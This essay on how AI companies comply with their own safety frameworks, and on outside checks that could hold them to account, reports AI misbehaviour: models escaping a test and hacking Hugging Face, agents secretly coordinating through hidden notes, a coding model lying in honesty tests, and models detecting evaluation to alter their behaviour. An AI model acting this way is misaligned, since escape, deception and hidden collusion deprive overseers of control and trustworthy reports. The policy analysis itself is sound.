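xAI published its full framework in August 2025, six months late. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time in the honesty test, well above the framework's limit of half. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI had also reserved the right to release a model whose benefits outweighed its risks, so it may not have broken the letter of its framework. But a limit that gives way within a week offers little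 protection.

Google's framework calls for new safety tests when an update makes a model materially better. In February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing tests still applied, and later said it had also run more. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the public had been using this new model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the old one. If so, the documentation was a week late, but Google may still have done the testing on time.

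The most serious dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released the same month. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It believed this model could not, but admitted it had no definitive way to test for that.

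OpenAI had a commercial reason to read its framework narrowly. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the model was part of the company's effort to regain the lead in AI coding. A breach could have legal consequences, because California's law on frameworks had taken effect in January. The state's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

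Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may be harder to enforce through the California law. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document to comply with that law, so breaking a promise in the policy would not necessarily break the law.

### Anthropic's restricted releases

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, that it had decided against a general release because of the large increase in capabilities.

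This is the best-known case of an AI company holding back a product. However, Anthropic wrote in the same system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*. One participant took this to mean that the policy had failed to restrict a dangerous model. Another replied that the model might pose a specific danger that the policy was not written to cover.

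Those reasons could include concern for the public, since the partners had time to repair flaws before attackers got similar tools. Self-interest would explain the decision about as well. A general release might have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and political anger, and a model too dangerous to sell openly attracts a lot of attention.

Anthropic's framework requires it to publish a discussion of risk when it releases a significantly more capable model, and it may have been late in doing so for Mythos. The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that partners had been using the model well before 7 April, the date from which Anthropic counted. Whether Anthropic was late depends on whether giving a model to partners counts as a public deployment.

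In June, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. It described Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and reserved Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Within days the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 under export controls, although Anthropic had judged the model safe enough to sell. Companies may now hold back models to avoid such an order, and outsiders would have trouble distinguishing that from compliance with a safety framework.

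### OpenAI's pause in training

OpenAI's August 2026 pause has the best claim to being a pause under a framework. OpenAI confirmed it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) described it as the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
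| --- | --- |
| July | Two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, break out of a test environment and hack the AI company Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra, a different unreleased model, has reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses that it paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run is still on hold |
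| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company has no plans to release it. It also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*). In July, several critics said the models in the Hugging Face break-in had already reached the Critical level. One of them, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, acknowledged that the definition was vague enough to dispute. OpenAI did not directly answer whether the models had reached that level.

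The framework probably did not cause the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused the training after the break-in to strengthen its infrastructure. Any company whose models had just escaped would need to fix the security holes, with or without a framework.

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, by contrast, match the framework in both timing and choice of model. The company extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with software tools once it concluded that the model might be Critical. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting for stricter security. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

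However, OpenAI also faced other pressures to delay the release. Members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*, a news report on Representative Ted Lieu's website. The Trump administration was designing a process for evaluating models before release, and OpenAI told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have been costly.

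These pressures explain why OpenAI wanted to look careful, but the framework was still relevant. Critics had spent July quoting the framework's rule about halting development, so carrying on as before would have been embarrassing. A published promise can have this effect even when nobody can enforce it, provided outsiders know enough to tell when it applies. In this case they did, because OpenAI had disclosed both the break-in and its assessment of Astra.

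It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule exactly. It slowed Astra's development but did not halt it completely. It formally rated the model Critical only on 1 September and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, so on OpenAI's reading the rule may never have required a full halt. Its tests did show improvement. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack the systems around them, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI ran these tests itself and decided on its own when to resume.

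OpenAI also slowed down, even though its closest rival, Anthropic, had declined to. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). One company can evidently delay for a few weeks even if its rivals don't, but delaying for a year would be much harder.

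### Staff who leave

Several people responsible for safety or ethics left OpenAI shortly before the pause. Axios named Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led the team on mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. Axios did not give their reasons for leaving, and the departures alone are weak evidence that OpenAI broke a commitment.

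They may still have influenced the company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left OpenAI without the pause. If he is right, employees can also apply pressure by threatening to leave. Timber companies and banks threatened to leave when criteria were too strict, whereas safety researchers are more likely to leave when a company is too lax. Their threat is serious because few other people can do their jobs. But if they do leave, the people most likely to object will be absent from the next decision, as happened when environmental groups left the Forest Stewardship Council.

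### Decisions that stay inside the company

These cases are not enough to calculate a compliance rate. Companies publicise their pauses, watchdogs look for breaches, and nobody outside the companies knows how many times a commitment applied. A company might have kept a commitment by abandoning a dangerous model or delaying one for months without telling anyone, and that case would not be counted.

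Breaches can also stay hidden, especially when they depend on judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky wrote that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" under Anthropic's old policy to find that no model had crossed one, though he does not believe this led the company to make unreasonable decisions. Outsiders often cannot check such decisions because they have neither the test results nor access to the internal discussion. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of 30 AI agents, and 23 of the agents had no published data from outside testing.

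Sometimes a company does not know whether it has kept its commitments. Forlini reported that, according to OpenAI's staff in August, the company's AI agents had worked together for months before the Hugging Face break-in, leaving each other notes on a message board that no employee knew about. At the time, OpenAI closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It could not have reported a breach it had not noticed, and an outside reviewer who relied on its records would have missed it too.

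## Which protections could carry over to AI safety frameworks

The protections that worked best in other industries gave someone outside the regulated firms the power to check a firm's work, block a change or refuse its product. In AI, most of the people in the most similar roles work for the AI company or need its permission to see anything. Governments have stronger powers but have only begun to use them.

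### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. This weakens some protections, although it should make the companies easier to watch. If there are five such companies, an evaluator that offends one may lose a fifth of its market. Shutting out a company would also disrupt the many businesses that depend on it, which is the problem browser makers had with Symantec.

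Ordinary users of AI have no equivalent of the Forest Stewardship Council's logo, but business customers have ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all hold certificates, according to CEPA, a think tank. Private certifiers check that a company has a process for assessing risks and responding to problems, but not that its models are safe. Because all three companies are certified, a buyer cannot use the certificate to choose the most careful of them.

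A gatekeeper who controls only sales has less power over an AI company than over a timber company, which earns nothing from a tree until someone buys the wood. An AI company can benefit from a model it never sells, for instance by using it to develop the next one. Models can also do damage before release. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from an internal test, so a control on sales would have come too late to stop them. The incident triggered no duty to disclose under California law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

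The risks also change quickly, so a rule that is hard to amend may soon protect against the wrong thing. International rivalry gives companies and governments a constant argument for loosening the rules. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Donald Trump did not want to cooperate much further. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked, since America was ahead. Dario Amodei proposes to combine regulation at home with strict controls on chip exports to China. That might protect America's lead for a while, but it gives Chinese companies no reason to be careful.

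Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rivals, is a further difficulty, as it was for the chemical industry and the banks' climate alliance. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how American antitrust law might treat AI companies that test each other's models, share incident reports, set common standards or agree to pause at a threshold. A joint pause is probably the hardest to defend, since cartels also work by agreeing to produce less. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter companies from cooperating, and suggests safe harbours, rules that shield specified kinds of cooperation.

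A safe harbour would need narrow limits, or companies could use it to lower their safeguards together. A law requiring the pause would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

### Outside approval and the default

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest AI equivalent of a separate voting chamber, but a Risk Report needs its approval only when the report relies heavily on what competitors are doing. Other companies leave more decisions to their boards and executives, and often do not make clear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks they studied a score of zero for the role of internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

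Any AI company can weaken its safety framework without the consent of people who have no stake in its success. Copying the forest label's chambers exactly would be a mistake, because timber companies used their veto mainly to block new obligations, and an AI company can already do that because it writes its own framework. Instead, a panel of independent scientists and civil society groups could hold a veto only over changes that weaken the framework. The panel would need to see confidential test results, and the company must not be able to dismiss its members.

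The default matters as much as the veto, and in AI the default usually favours release. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, before blocking a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The model would therefore stay on sale if the evidence were unclear.

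American medical devices have the opposite default. A new device that needs authorisation stays off the market until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants it, and the agency can later withdraw that authorisation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the accountability of this system as strong. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025, so a strict default does not necessarily stop a technology. But most of those devices do one narrow job that reviewers can assess, and none used generative AI. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a slow or understaffed regulator could hold up all of them.

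### Auditors whom the company does not choose

AI companies usually decide which outsiders may test their models and how much they may see. The White House accord of September 2026 seems to leave this unchanged. Companies that signed it would partner with an "independent external auditor", and a committee of each company's board would consider the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

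Anthropic's draft bill would let a company pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But an evaluator who gives one model a bad report may not be hired to assess the next one. The draft also set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The vehicle inspections in Chile suggest that his concern is justified.

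In a November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Licensing would keep out incompetent evaluators, and the rest would risk losing their licences if they misreported. That would not be enough by itself, because the auditors in Gujarat misreported pollution even though they could lose their licences. Amodei also wants evaluators embedded in each company with "roughly employee-like access", and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. They might notice things that a visiting auditor would miss, such as AI agents leaving each other notes. But if the company selects them and can end the arrangement, they have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

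A closer copy of the Gujarat reform would have every developer pay into a common fund. A public body would use the fund to pay the evaluators it assigns and a second team that repeats some of their tests. Publicly funded testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute already avoid the conflict of interest in being paid by the developers they test, though they still depend on those developers for access.

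Repeating the tests may be less informative for AI models than it was in Gujarat, where unannounced visits gave factories little chance to prepare. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Evaluators would therefore also need records of what the models do in ordinary use.

### Gatekeepers who could refuse

Cloud providers could make safety a condition of renting out the computing power that AI companies need, but they have little reason to. They earn money from the rentals, and they have also invested in AI companies, Amazon and Google in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. Google also builds competing models, so it would have a worse conflict of interest than it has over web certificates.

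Large customers could write safety conditions into their contracts, as the US government did with the LEED standard for green buildings. But browser makers were able to enforce limits on certificate lifetimes partly because software could read the expiry date on every certificate. A bank that buys access to a model cannot see whether the developer was honest about the model reaching a capability threshold.

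Governments are the strongest candidates for blocking a model, and the American government has already done so. A June 2026 executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. But that same month, an export-control order from the Commerce Department kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market until 1 July. In October, an analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing arrangement.

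Gatekeeping loses much of its benefit when the gatekeeper's criteria are secret, because companies cannot prepare for them and outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal was about safety or politics. A gatekeeper can also act against a safeguard. Texas, for example, used its power over public contracts to punish banks for belonging to a climate alliance.

### Reasons for every change

Publishing reasons for changes is the easiest of these protections to adopt, and AI companies already publish some. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

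However, a company can give a reason without giving evidence, and it can leave out the change that matters most. Anthropic's change log omitted the broader competitor clause it adopted in 2024. A better rule would require the company to provide a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts and have an outside reviewer confirm that its list of changes was complete. The company would also have to publish its evidence before the change took effect. The Science Based Targets initiative followed a similar order, so its board's plan for carbon credits had to go through a review of the evidence.

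### Laws, accords and proposals

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI originally opposed the law but asked California in August 2026 to extend it to models in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but apparently not a model sabotaging its own developer's safety research.

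New York's RAISE Act is the other main state law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says California and New York law already require developers to publish safety frameworks and test results, and it recommends adding regular risk reports and independent evaluation. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. After criticism, the company said this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

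The European Union has stronger powers. Companies can show compliance with its AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after their models escaped from tests. The investigations may settle whether the Act covers models that are still being tested, which some lawyers argue are protected by an exemption for research.

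The White House accord has no comparable force. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

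Amodei's November essay sets out what such a law might contain. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI systems improving themselves, and some control over the industry's overall pace. The government could block releases and internal training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The proposal goes well beyond the leaked draft, which let the government act only through a court and in narrow cases.

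The proposed limit on self-improvement would make a company wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic has imposed only 14 days on itself. A company in a stag hunt would behave this way, accepting a long delay if its rivals had to wait too but only a short one if they didn't. The gap also gives critics a reason to ask how much Anthropic would do without a law.

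David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed costs that start-ups cannot. This objection is fair for rules that cover every model but weaker for rules that cover only frontier companies. California already applies its framework requirement only to large developers. But exempting small companies leaves a gap, because people can download and modify some small models and remove their safeguards.

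Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different conflict of interest. Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit that applies to everyone could help the leader stay ahead. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the limit, but not a reason to have no limit. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

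Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto any regulation they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

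### Fines for breaking one's own promises

If the law fines a company for breaking its own framework, the company partly decides what it can be fined for. Suppose it is choosing between two promises. The first is to block at least 95% of dangerous requests in a published test, and the company thinks it has a 20% chance of falling short in any year. The second is to take "appropriate measures" against them, which it can hardly fail to do. If the fine is $1 million, the precise promise has an expected cost of $200,000 a year, while the vague one costs almost nothing.

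A larger fine does not solve this. Raising it to $100 million would give the company a much stronger reason to keep a precise promise, but the expected cost of making one would also rise to $20 million.

Companies appear to respond this way. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53, and OpenAI answered an alleged breach by calling its own wording ambiguous. But the fines did not create the vagueness. In a 2025 study published before the law took effect, Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks already used phrases such as "may consider" for actions as important as pausing development. A fine of $1 million is also too small to explain much. An official finding that a company broke its commitments would probably hurt more, and a company can also avoid that by being vague.

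The law could discourage vague promises by requiring specific details and fining companies that leave them out. In the example, if the vague promise led to a guaranteed fine of $1 million, the company would be better off making the precise promise, which has an expected cost of $200,000. The required details could include a measurable limit on risk, which almost all current frameworks lack.

A company could still choose an easy number, as xAI did when it allowed a model to lie almost half the time in a test. Someone outside the company would therefore have to judge whether the number was demanding enough, which comes close to writing the standard. A more modest remedy is to interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have had to apply the disputed safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex.

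### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

Another design would let a company tighten its framework immediately but require outside approval to loosen it. Unlike the forest label's chamber veto, this would not obstruct new protections. It would also avoid the effect of the 2013 change to the organic sunset vote, which kept exemptions in place when the board was divided. Someone would still have to decide which changes count as loosening.

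Some are easy to classify, such as Anthropic's July 2026 change to its threshold for automated research, which was plainly a loosening. Its mixed revision in May of the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is harder to classify, as two invented models illustrate:

| What the model can do | Threshold before May 2026 | Threshold since May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A greatly helps a team of experts make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19, but cannot replace a rare specialist | Crosses it | Does not cross it |
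| Model B can replace a rare specialist, but only for a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19 | Does not cross it | Crosses it |

The company could call this revision a tightening because of Model B, and critics could call it a loosening because of Model A. The better description depends on how likely each kind of model is and how much harm it would do, and experts could reasonably disagree about both. If the company itself decides which description applies, the rule does not restrain it.

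One option is to compare the total risk before and after a change. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses regulating companies by their assessed risk, for example with a limit of 1% existential risk per month. Such a limit would give companies a reason to use safer methods, even much less efficient ones. But these assessments are subjective, as the proposal says. One assessor might estimate that the May revision raised the monthly risk from 0.8% to 0.9%, and another that it lowered the risk by the same amount.

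A simpler rule would avoid classifying the revision as a whole. The company could add a new threshold at any time, but the old one would stay in force until an outside body agreed to remove it. Models A and B would then both require safeguards. The outside body would only have to decide whether there was new evidence that models like A no longer needed them, which is the same evidence that distinguishes adaptation from erosion.

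This rule has drawbacks. Old thresholds would accumulate, and staff would spend time on tests that were no longer very informative. The company could also replace a hard test with an easier one without changing the threshold's wording, so the rule would have to cover test methods too. And a company that cannot easily undo a strict commitment may hesitate to make it. Letting it adopt new safeguards for a trial year would reduce that hesitation, but it might then call every new safeguard a trial.

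The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices that keep changing after they reach the market. A manufacturer can agree with the agency on a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out in advance what it may change and how it will check the result. When an AI company adopts a threshold, it could get an outside body to approve a list of findings that would justify relaxing it. If researchers later made one of those findings, the company could relax the threshold quickly. A rival's careless release would not justify doing so unless the outside body had agreed to put it on the list.
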